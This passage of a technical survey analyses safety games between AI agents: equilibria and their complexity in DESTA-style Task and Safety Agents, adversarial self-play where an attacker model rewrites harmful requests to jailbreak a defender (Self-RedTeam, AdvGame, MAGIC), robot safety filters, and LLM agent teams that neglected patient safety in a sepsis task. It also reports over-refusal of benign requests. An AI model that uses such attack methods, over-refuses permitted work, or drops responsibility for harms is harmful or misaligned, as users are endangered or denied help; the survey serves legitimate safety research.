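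In that game, the editor could produce its preferred action regardless of what the utility maximizer proposed. The utility maximizer's separate objective would then have no effect on the final policy, so SEditor is better understood as one constrained objective trained in two parts. The proposals help during training by giving an imperfect editor a useful starting point.

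## Whether both agents can settle on stable policies (1964–2026)

DESTA's convergence theorems assume the Task Agent's policy is fixed. When both agents learn, each change in one agent's policy alters the problem the other is solving. Training can settle only at a Nash equilibrium, so the game must have one.

### An equilibrium exists if both agents may randomise

Fink (1964) proved in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* that every discounted game with finitely many agents, states and actions has an equilibrium in stationary policies. The proof builds on Shapley's contraction argument.

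1. Take any set of policies. For each agent, the others' policies define an MDP, and repeated guesses converge to the best values the agent can reach in it.
2. In each state, collect all the action probabilities that achieve those values. If two choices are equally good, so is any mixture of them, so this set has no gaps.
3. A fixed-point theorem by Kakutani then guarantees that some set of policies is among its own best responses.

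Fink notes that the proof still works if the designer restricts the agents to part of the policy space, as long as that part is closed and contains every mixture of its policies. For example, the designer could require the Safety Agent to take over at least one time in ten. The proof would not cover a ban on randomising, because mixing "always take over" with "never take over" produces a randomised policy, which the ban excludes.

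The harbour example shows what can go wrong. When proposals are unseen, the original version has a deterministic equilibrium in which the tug tows every ferry. The designer might try to discourage dangerous proposals by deducting 1 from the Task Agent's reward whenever the Safety Agent overrides a fast proposal.

| | Safety Agent: ∅ | Safety Agent: tow |
|---|---|---|
| **Task Agent: fast** | 10, −8 | 1, −3 |
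| **Task Agent: slow** | 6, 0 | 2, −3 |

If the Safety Agent always sends the tug, the Task Agent now prefers to go slow. If the Task Agent always goes slow, the Safety Agent stops sending the tug, the Task Agent goes fast again, and the Safety Agent goes back to sending the tug. The game therefore has no equilibrium if the Safety Agent can use only deterministic policies.

The only stationary equilibrium is mixed. Let p be the probability of a fast proposal and x the probability that the Safety Agent lets a proposal through. Each agent must be indifferent between its two actions:

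- For the Safety Agent, −8p = −3, so p = 3/8.
- For the Task Agent, 10x + (1 − x) = 6x + 2(1 − x), so x = 0.2.

The average payoffs are 2.8 for the Task Agent and −3 for the Safety Agent. The Task Agent gains from its own penalty, since it earned only 2 under permanent towing. The harbour is worse off because 7.5% of crossings are now fast and untowed, which raises average damage from 0 to 0.6 per crossing.

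A larger penalty makes this worse. At a penalty of 4, the Safety Agent lets half the proposals through and the average damage rises to 1.5. The Task Agent still proposes fast 3/8 of the time, because that probability depends only on the Safety Agent's rewards. Lowering the intervention cost c from 3 to 1 would reduce the probability to 1/8.

DESTA's yes-or-no intervention policy rules out the mixed equilibrium, although the published pseudocode, which samples the decision, could in principle represent it.

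### Seeing the proposal is not always enough

If the Safety Agent sees each proposal, the Task Agent in the harbour still does best by going slow, so the penalty does not prevent a deterministic equilibrium there. But taking turns does not guarantee one in every game.

Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, give a counterexample that amounts to passing a token. The player holding the token either keeps it and earns 1, or sends it to the other player. Player 1 also earns 3 whenever player 2 keeps the token, and player 2 earns 3 whenever player 1 sends it. With a discount factor of 0.75, under any pair of deterministic policies, one player would do better by changing its own policy. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends the token with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends it with probability 5/12.

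DESTA's rules allow the same cycle. Suppose a ferry can work in an inner or an outer harbour. The Safety Agent's only override is to make the ferry change harbours, at an intervention cost of 7. The discount factor is again 0.75.

| Executed action | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay in the inner harbour** | 1 | 7 |
| **Move to the outer harbour** | 0 | 4 |
| **Stay in the outer harbour** | 3 | 6 |
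| **Return to the inner harbour** | 0 | 0 |

- If the Task Agent always moves to the outer harbour and tries to stay there, the Safety Agent loses 22.9 by sending it back each time and 24 by leaving it there. It sends the ferry back.
- If the Safety Agent sends it back, the Task Agent earns 4 by staying in the inner harbour and nothing by moving out, so it stays.
- If the Task Agent stays in the inner harbour, the Safety Agent loses 28 by sending a ferry back there and 24 by leaving it in the outer harbour. It stops sending ferries back.
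- The Task Agent then earns 9 by moving out and 4 by staying, so it moves out, and the cycle starts again.

The Task Agent could also propose to return by itself. But the Safety Agent would then not override a proposal to stay, and staying earns the Task Agent more. No deterministic policy for the Safety Agent is part of an equilibrium here, even if the Task Agent may randomise, and whether or not the Safety Agent sees the proposals. The game has no penalty for overrides either, so DESTA's published restrictions alone can rule out an equilibrium.

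Games with no deterministic stationary equilibrium seem to be uncommon. Zinkevich and colleagues generated 1,000 random turn-taking games for each of several sizes, and at most about 5% lacked such an equilibrium. Safety problems are not random games, however, so this result does not indicate how often DESTA's games would lack one.

At a mixed equilibrium of these games, the player whose turn it is has equal Q-values for the actions it randomizes between, so the Q-values do not determine how often it should choose each. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that two games can have identical equilibrium Q-values for both players but different equilibria. Methods that derive a policy from Q-values alone therefore cannot find stationary equilibria in general.

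Their alternative is a *cyclic equilibrium*, in which the agents rotate through a fixed sequence of policies and neither gains by departing from it. In 99.99% of the random turn-taking games, value iteration converged to a cycle of at most 100 policies. A Safety Agent using such a solution would need to track its position in the cycle, because the right action depends on that position as well as on the state.

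### How hard it is to compute an equilibrium

Fink proved that an equilibrium exists, but his proof gives no efficient way to find one. Complexity theorists place the task of finding it in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. The problem that defines the class involves a huge directed graph in which each point has at most one arrow in and one out. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of some path. An end must exist, but following the arrows to it could take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in the class, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody knows an efficient method for any PPAD-complete problem.

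*On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, which Mguni co-wrote, proves that approximating a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-complete. The problem is already PPAD-hard for games with a single state and no future, which are ordinary payoff tables. The new result is that adding states does not make it harder than PPAD.

That argument for hardness does not cover turn-based games, because with a single state only one agent would have a choice, and it would take its best action. It does not cover DESTA either, because a one-state DESTA game is easy to solve. In the solution, the Task Agent proposes its highest-reward action and the Safety Agent responds. If the Safety Agent overrides that action, the proposal has no effect, so the Task Agent has no reason to change it.

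Two papers from 2022 settled the question for turn-taking games in general:

- Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that the problem is PPAD-hard with only two players, a discount factor of 1/2 and a fixed margin of error.
- Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved hardness for turn-taking games with many players.

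Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, completed the two-player case by proving that finding an exact equilibrium is also in PPAD. They showed that finding an approximate equilibrium is hard for any error below about 0.0006, when rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and returns are averaged to the same scale.

These results concern the worst games in each class. In DESTA's games, an override makes the proposal irrelevant, and none of these proofs shows that the hard cases fit this pattern. Jin and colleagues identify an easy kind of turn-taking game, in which each player earns rewards of one sign in a single state that it controls. DESTA does not qualify because, when the Safety Agent sees proposals, the Task Agent collects its reward after the Safety Agent's move, in a state that the Safety Agent controls.

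Policies that depend on the time step avoid much of the difficulty. If the agents take turns, a designer who knows the game can choose a distant final step, find the best action there, and work backwards. Only one agent chooses at each step, so the resulting policies can be deterministic. Discounting makes what happens after the final step almost irrelevant.

Daskalakis and colleagues provide a polynomial-time algorithm for agents that have to learn the game as they play. It finds a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, where a referee draws a joint plan at random and neither agent gains by refusing in advance to follow it. In turn-taking games, this is equivalent to a Nash equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that agents that move simultaneously need a shared source of random numbers even after training. A designer who runs both agents can easily supply one.

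The algorithm is still impractical at the discount factors DESTA uses, because the guaranteed number of training runs grows with 1/(1 − γ)¹⁰, which is 10²⁰ when γ is 0.99. A referee does not help either if the policies must ignore the time step. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves that the stationary version is PPAD-complete even when one player controls all the transitions and each player has two actions.

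### Letting one agent commit first

A designer could avoid the search for mutual best responses by fixing the Safety Agent's policy and letting the Task Agent adapt to it. The Safety Agent is then the leader in a Stackelberg game.

In the harbour with unseen proposals and a penalty of 1, the Task Agent goes slow if the Safety Agent lets through fewer than 20% of proposals. At 19%, the Safety Agent loses 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 per crossing, compared with 3 at the Nash equilibrium, and no boat suffers damage. The Safety Agent can bring its loss as close to 2.4 as it likes by approaching 20% from below. At exactly 20%, the Task Agent is indifferent between slow and fast, and if it chooses fast, the Safety Agent loses 4. The Safety Agent therefore has no best commitment.

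Kudo and Akimoto assume a fixed rule for breaking such ties, but a best stationary commitment may still not exist. In their two-state game, the leader keeps the follower in one state by threatening a penalty in the other. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a bonus of 1 for moving, the threat works only if the penalty exceeds 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Even then, the best commitment depends on the starting state.

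A designer who knows the starting state can choose the best commitment for that state. When the starting state is unknown, Kudo and Akimoto propose looking for a policy whose value to the leader cannot rise in one state without falling in another. Their algorithm never lowers the leader's value in any state as it improves the policy. Their proof that it reaches such a policy covers only a leader that maximises its immediate reward alone. The proof would apply to the harbour, where every crossing is separate, but not to a Safety Agent that has to act two steps before a robot reaches an open hatch.

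### When independent learning does converge

In practice, each agent usually improves its own policy without solving for an equilibrium. There is a class of games in which this works. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define a *Markov potential game* as one with a single function Φ that records every agent's gains. If agent i changes its policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′ while the others keep theirs, then in every state s

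Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ),

where π₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' policies. The agents may earn different amounts, but whenever one of them gains by changing its policy, Φ rises by the same amount.

Suppose each agent uses policy gradient, repeatedly adjusting its action probabilities in the direction that raises its own return. In a potential game, these separate adjustments add up to one uphill step on Φ. With small enough steps, Φ keeps rising until no adjustment helps much. Each agent then faces an MDP, where having no small improvement left also means having no large one. The policies are therefore close to a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily the one with the highest Φ.

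A potential game also has a deterministic equilibrium. If the agents start from policies that maximise Φ and each in turn switches to a deterministic best response, Φ stays at its maximum because a best response cannot lower it. The resulting policies are therefore still an equilibrium.

The proven rates are slow when agents estimate their gradients from experience. Leonardos and colleagues' bound on the number of updates grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the remaining error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 64. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to 1/ε⁵ for a version that can handle very large state spaces.

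A simple test can rule out a potential. Change one agent's action at a time until play returns to the starting outcome, and add up the gains of whichever agent moved. Φ ends where it began, so in a potential game the gains must sum to zero. In the original harbour game, without the penalty:

| Change | Who moves | Mover's gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Untowed slow to untowed fast** | Task Agent | 10 − 6 = 4 |
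| **Untowed fast to towed fast** | Safety Agent | −3 − (−8) = 5 |
| **Towed fast to towed slow** | Task Agent | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| **Towed slow to untowed slow** | Safety Agent | 0 − (−3) = 3 |

The gains around the loop total 12, not zero, so this is not a potential game. Rescaling the agents' rewards by different positive factors would not bring the total to zero, because no gain in the loop is negative.

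Failing the test removes the guarantee of convergence, but the agents may still settle. Three versions of the harbour game give different results under policy gradient:

| Version | What the agents do |
|---|---|
| **Proposals unseen, no penalty** | Settle on permanent towing |
| **Proposals unseen, penalty of 1** | Circle the mixed equilibrium |
| **Proposals seen, with or without the penalty** | Settle on slow, untowed crossings |

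In the second version, the Task Agent gains 5x − 1 by choosing fast over slow, and the Safety Agent gains 3 − 8p by letting a proposal through instead of towing. Fast proposals therefore become more common while x is above 0.2, and towing becomes more common while p is above 3/8. With very small steps, the probabilities circle the equilibrium at p = 3/8 and x = 0.2 without approaching it. With larger steps, they spiral away from it.

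Cycling can benefit at least one agent. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* discusses two well-known games in which standard learning rules cycle through six outcomes. In one of them, payoffs on the cycle can be much better than at the equilibrium. If the ferry and the tug spent equal time in each of the four outcomes in the penalised game, the Task Agent would average 4.75 instead of 2.8. The Safety Agent would average −3.5 instead of −3, and a quarter of all crossings would cause damage.

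Checking each state's rewards separately is not enough to show that a larger game has a potential. Leonardos and colleagues give an example in which agent A earns 2 in one state and agent B earns 2 in the other. The state stays the same if their actions match and changes if they differ. Neither agent's action affects its immediate reward, but the agents earn more in different states, so the game has no deterministic equilibrium. The Task Agent and the Safety Agent could conflict in the same way if one earned more near the water and the other had lower costs inland.

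Giving both agents the same reward is the surest way to create a potential, since that reward then serves as Φ. If each agent in the original harbour game received the sum of the two rewards, an untowed slow crossing would be worth 6, an untowed fast one 2 and any towed one −1. Policy gradient would lead both agents to the untowed slow crossing even if the Safety Agent could not see the proposals. Overman and Bayati (2025) prove in *The Oversight Game* that, under a potential structure and a further assumption, if an AI agent gains by acting more autonomously, the human's value does not fall. With a shared reward, however, the designer again has to decide how much task reward a damaged boat is worth, which DESTA's separate rewards were meant to avoid.

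## Other two-player safety games for language models and robots (2023–2026)

Most other two-player safety games give one agent both the task and the safety objective. The second agent is usually an opponent that earns reward when the first fails. The table compares these designs with DESTA.

| Design | Who has the task objective | Who has the safety objective | Zero-sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DESTA** | Task Agent | Safety Agent | No |
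| **Attacker and defender language models** | Defender | Defender | Depends on the version |
| **Robot and adversary** | Robot | Robot | Yes |
| **Two competing robots** | Each robot | Each robot | Yes |
| **Team of language-model agents with a safety lead** | Whole team | Whole team, with one agent responsible for the final result | No, the goal is shared |

### An attacker and a defender with opposite rewards

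Developers usually make a language model safer by repeatedly finding requests that draw harmful answers and then retraining the model to refuse them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces this cycle with a game called Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender and learns both roles at the same time.

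1. The attacker receives a harmful or benign request and rewrites it without changing its intent.
2. The defender sees only the rewritten request, and answers or refuses.
3. A judge model labels whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.

The labels determine the defender's reward, and the attacker receives the same number with the sign reversed. Write h for the weight on avoiding harmful answers and f for the weight on refusing only when appropriate. The defender's rewards are then:

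| | Safe answer | Refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | h − f | h + f | −h − f |
| **Benign request** | h + f | h − f | −h + f |

Benign requests are essential because a defender that received only harmful ones could get the maximum reward by refusing everything. Small extra rewards for following the output format and preserving the request's intent are separate from the zero-sum part of the game.

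Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe response to every request. The proof assumes that a harmful answer scores −1 and a refusal never scores below 0.

1. Suppose some request always drew a harmful answer. An attacker that sent only that request would hold the defender to −1.
2. At an equilibrium, the attacker's policy is already at least as damaging as any alternative, so the defender's average score would be −1.
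3. A defender that refused everything would score at least 0. The original defender could therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the equilibrium.

"Safe" here means that the judge model does not label the answer harmful. The theorem describes an equilibrium but does not prove that training reaches one. With the rewards in the table, its assumptions require h to be larger than f, because otherwise a harmful answer to a benign request would not score below 0.

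Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On one benchmark, the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, gave harmful answers to 16.9% of disguised harmful requests before training and 8.0% after. Training the defender on a fixed set of requests instead reduced the rate only to 12.2%. The model still answered about 96% of benign requests on a test of excessive refusal. In a harder test, where an automated attacker could continue the conversation over several turns, its success rate fell only from 76% to 66%, so the trained model was still far from the safety that the theorem describes.

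The game's reward also measures helpfulness narrowly, since it counts refusals but not the quality of answers. When the models reasoned privately before responding, Qwen2.5-14B's win rate against GPT-4o on a conversation benchmark fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding ordinary training on helpful answers raised the win rate to 38.1%. A version without private reasoning did not have this problem.

### Why the rewards may not be exact opposites

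Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy. The attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal, so it has no incentive to find the failures that matter.

Their method, AdvGame, rewards the attacker for getting the defender to mistake one kind of request for the other. On a harmful request, the attacker earns reward if the defender complies. On a benign request, it earns reward if the defender declines. In a simplified scoring for a harmful request, the difference looks like this:

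| Defender's output | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward if zero-sum | Attacker's reward in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Declines and offers safe information** | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Complies** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Gibberish** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The defender still has both objectives, helpfulness on benign requests and safety on harmful ones. AdvGame uses separate models for the attacker and the defender because Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write effective attacks cannot be a safe defender. Its judge compares two outputs and picks the better one, which they consider more reliable than scoring each one.

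They also argue that the game has exactly one equilibrium. Each model incurs a penalty for moving away from its original version, so the defender has a single best policy for answering each prompt. Given that policy, the attacker has a single best policy for rewriting each request. This reasoning assumes that the defender can tell which request a prompt came from. If the same prompt could come from a harmful request or a benign one, the defender's best policy would depend on how often the attacker used the prompt for each.

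The equilibrium does not guarantee safe answers, because the best policy under the penalty never reduces an answer's probability to zero. If the penalty has strength β, this policy weights each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β). Paulus and colleagues set β to 0.1, so if a safe answer's reward is 1 higher than a harmful one's, the odds of giving the safe answer rather than the harmful one rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Liu and colleagues train with a similar penalty, but their theorem does not include it.

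Paulus and colleagues tested several versions of AdvGame on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests on two benchmarks that received a harmful answer.

| Training method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| **None (original model)** | 31.6 | 69.6 |
| **Self-RedTeam** | 16.8 | 41.1 |
| **AdvGame with a standard algorithm and scored outputs** | 14.9 | 22.3 |
| **Full AdvGame** | 4.7 | 8.5 |
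| **Full AdvGame, but the attacker does not improve** | 5.1 | 16.6 |
| **Full AdvGame, but the judge scores outputs separately** | 14.1 | 30.8 |
| **Full AdvGame without model averaging** | 19.9 | 49.5 |

The third row is the closest comparison with Self-RedTeam because it mainly changes the attacker's reward and uses separate models. Those changes helped considerably on WildJailbreak but little on HarmBench, and the figures do not separate their effects. Training details mattered more than whether the attacker improved. Dropping model averaging, which generates training examples with a running average of recent models instead of the latest one, caused the largest loss.

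Full AdvGame left Qwen's general knowledge intact and reduced its compliance with benign WildJailbreak requests from 100% to 94.4%. Llama 3.1-8B's compliance fell much more, from 98.8% to 69.9%, so part of Llama's safety improvement may come from refusing more often.

### Moving in turn, and safety for each response

In a Nash equilibrium, the defender can still have an unsafe policy for requests the attacker never sends. Suppose the attacker always sends request A, for which the defender's best option is a refusal worth 0. On request B, the defender would give a helpful answer worth 1 half the time and a harmful answer worth −1 the other half. B also averages 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to it. The defender gains nothing by improving its policy for B, because the attacker never sends it. These policies therefore form an equilibrium.

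*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by modelling the attacker and defender as moving in turn. It requires a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best response to every possible request, including those the attacker never sends. The same requirement ruled out permanent towing in the harbour example when the Safety Agent could see proposals.

Their theorem assumes that the defender always has a safe fallback, such as refusing, with a reward of at least 0. At a subgame-perfect equilibrium, every response the defender might give must be at least as good as that fallback, so none can be unsafe. This guarantee holds for each response, whereas Liu and colleagues' result holds only on average when the defender randomises.

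The defender in MAGIC again has both objectives. Apart from a formatting reward, the attacker's reward is the opposite of the defender's, so MAGIC keeps the zero-sum structure that Paulus and colleagues reject. Wen and colleagues train the attacker and defender as separate models, alternately freezing one while the other learns. They acknowledge that finding an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models, so the theorem describes a target for training.

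Their tests on Qwen2.5-7B separate the effect of having an attacker from the effect of letting it learn. The first two columns use WildJailbreak, and the third is a win rate on a conversation benchmark.

| Training method | Harmful requests that drew a harmful answer (%) | Benign requests answered (%) | Conversation win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None (original model)** | 70.1 | 99.2 | 33.7 |
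| **Self-RedTeam** | 44.2 | 98.0 | 34.3 |
| **Defender trained without an attacker** | 12.7 | 49.6 | 34.5 |
| **Defender trained against a fixed attacker** | 12.7 | 91.6 | 23.5 |
| **Full MAGIC** | 19.8 | 96.8 | 33.2 |

On this benchmark, letting the attacker learn made the defender less safe but much more helpful. By contrast, Paulus and colleagues found that a learning attacker improved safety and left helpfulness about the same. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because the papers use different judges. With Liu and colleagues' judge, the original Qwen2.5-7B gives harmful answers to 86.4% of the harmful WildJailbreak requests, compared with about 70% in the other two papers.

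In long conversations, MAGIC also falls far short of its theoretical guarantee. In a test that allowed ten attempts per harmful request, at least one attempt succeeded for 85.4% of requests, down from 94.9% for the original model.

### A robot against an adversary

In the language-model games, the designer trains the attacker to expose failures. A robot's opponent can instead represent anything the designer cannot control, such as wind or a person in the way. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) defines a zero-sum Markov game of this kind. The agent maximises its task reward while avoiding unsafe states, and the adversary tries to reduce that reward and push the agent into those states.

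The safety objective is stricter than a constrained MDP's budget. Each state has a safety cost c(s) and is unsafe if that cost exceeds a threshold τ. The total violation is the sum of max(0, c(s) − τ) over all steps, so a safe step cannot compensate for an unsafe one. With a threshold of 0.5, two states with costs of 0.1 and 0.9 meet the limit on average, but their total violation is 0.4.

To avoid unsafe states, the agent must also avoid states from which the adversary can force it into one. Xiong and colleagues find these by working backwards from the last step. At each earlier step, a state is dangerous if the adversary can answer every action of the agent with a reply that might lead to a dangerous state. An action is safe if the adversary has no such reply to it.

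For example, suppose a robot on a quay can move one metre per step in either direction, and a gust can push it up to two metres towards the water. Against the strongest gusts, even a robot that always moves away from the water loses a metre per step. With three steps left, it is therefore in danger within three metres of the edge. At five metres, it can safely stay put or move away. If it moved towards the water, a strong gust could leave it two metres from the edge with two steps left, which is too close.

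Both agents choose simultaneously, so the learning algorithm computes an equilibrium in which the agent may randomise among its safe actions. The robot does not know at first which states are unsafe or where each action leads. It treats states and actions as safe until its data suggest otherwise, so it makes mistakes early on. Xiong and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total violation after T steps grows no faster than

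√(ST) + S²ABH²,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A and B are the numbers of actions available to the agent and the adversary, and H is the length of an episode. Once T is large enough for the first term to dominate, a hundredfold increase in steps raises the bound only tenfold, so the average violation per step falls towards zero. The shortfall in task reward, compared with the equilibrium value, also grows in proportion to √T.

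These guarantees require a starting state from which the robot can stay safe whatever the adversary does. They also apply only to finite games small enough for the algorithm to keep counts for every state and pair of actions. Within those limits, they cover learning against an active second agent, whereas DESTA's convergence theorems assume a fixed Task Agent.

### Two robots with tasks of their own

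In Wu and colleagues' Safety-Critical Markov Game, each player has its own task and safety requirement, and a player that violates its requirement loses immediately. One safety margin measures how close a robot is to falling or leaving the field, and another measures its distance from the opponent. A violation occurs when either margin becomes negative.

A collision could violate both players' requirements at once, so the game needs a rule for assigning fault. In the robot touchdown game, the robot moving faster towards the other is at fault, so it takes a loss and its opponent gains the same amount. Since the task rewards are also opposite, the whole game is zero-sum. Wu and colleagues use standard theory based on Shapley's theorem to show that the game has a value.

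Although the game's reward combines task and safety, the safety filter learns separately, before the task policy. It consists of a fallback policy, which tries to keep the robot safe, and a *critic*, a network that estimates whether an action leaves the robot able to stay safe. At each control step:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. If the critic rates the action as safe against the worst opponent response, the filter lets it through.
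3. Otherwise, the filter searches for the nearest action that the critic accepts.
4. If the search fails, the fallback policy takes over.

The third step resembles Dalal and colleagues' safety layer, but the critic looks beyond the next moment and allows for a hostile opponent.

The proof that filtering does not reduce performance assumes perfect filters, players committed to safe policies, and a starting state from which each player can remain safe whatever the other does. Even then, the result compares a filtered policy only with other safe policies. Suppose a robot could usually win by running close past its opponent, but the two could collide if the opponent suddenly lunged. The filter would block this move even if the opponent never lunged, so a robot willing to take the risk might win more often.

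In simulation, the robots trained with the filter won 76.5% of symmetric games and avoided violations in 90.0%. The violations in the other 10% show that the learned filter is imperfect, so the theorem does not strictly apply to these robots. Their strongest opponent in the tournament won 11 percentage points more games than it lost against them, compared with 54 to 75 points for the strongest opponents of the other methods.

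Wu and colleagues also added the same filter to policies already trained without it. In symmetric games, this raised the share of games without violations by as much as 22.4 percentage points and changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a second game, where one robot attacked and the other defended, the filter reduced the win rates of three of the four policies, one of them from 68.1% to 46.0%. These policies kept proposing actions that the filter had to replace, because they had never learned to work with it.

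This is a reason to be cautious about adding DESTA's Safety Agent to a finished controller. Mguni and colleagues tested that setup only on a small route network, with no opponent who could exploit the interruptions.

Hardware trials against a person gave similar results, though there were only ten per role. The robot trained with the filter succeeded in seven attacks and seven defences, compared with five attacks and six defences for the next-best method.

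### Naming one agent as safety lead

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of language-model agents that all use the same model and work towards the same goals. One experiment made a member of the team safety lead through written instructions, without training or a separate reward, so it does not test DESTA's division of objectives. Like DESTA's Safety Agent, however, the lead could override other agents' work, since it had authority to change any file in the project.

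In the main task, a project manager and eight programmers built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to limit the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Nobody could achieve both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to meet the safety goal would raise the average cost to at least $1,445.

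Single agents usually favoured safety more than teams did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose diffusion of responsibility as the explanation. Agents in teams kept to their assigned parts, tested the complete system less often, and were less likely to fix problems they found. Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety. Naming a lead helped much more, especially when the manager also wrote a safety requirements document.

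The table shows how many more cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, averaged across models. The last column shows how much of that difference remained after accounting for whether any agent tested the system, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain (percentage points) | Gain after accounting for these behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| **Single agent** | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| **Team with a safety lead** | 26.4 | 6.4 |
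| **Team with a safety document** | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| **Team with both** | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the lead's benefit therefore coincided with better testing and repair, while the document seems to have made individual decisions more cautious. This analysis is not conclusive because the model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to each run's outcome. It did, however, have to support its labels with quotations.

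The lead was less reliable on a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. Combining the lead with the document worked best on this task, but with one model, the team using both scored 8 points below the single agent. All five models came from Anthropic, so the results may not extend to other developers' models.

The remedy also requires someone with the authority to appoint a lead. *Worse Together* (2026) points out that appointing one is not always possible when agents belonging to different users start interacting on their own. Those agents may also have competing goals, unlike the teams in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments.
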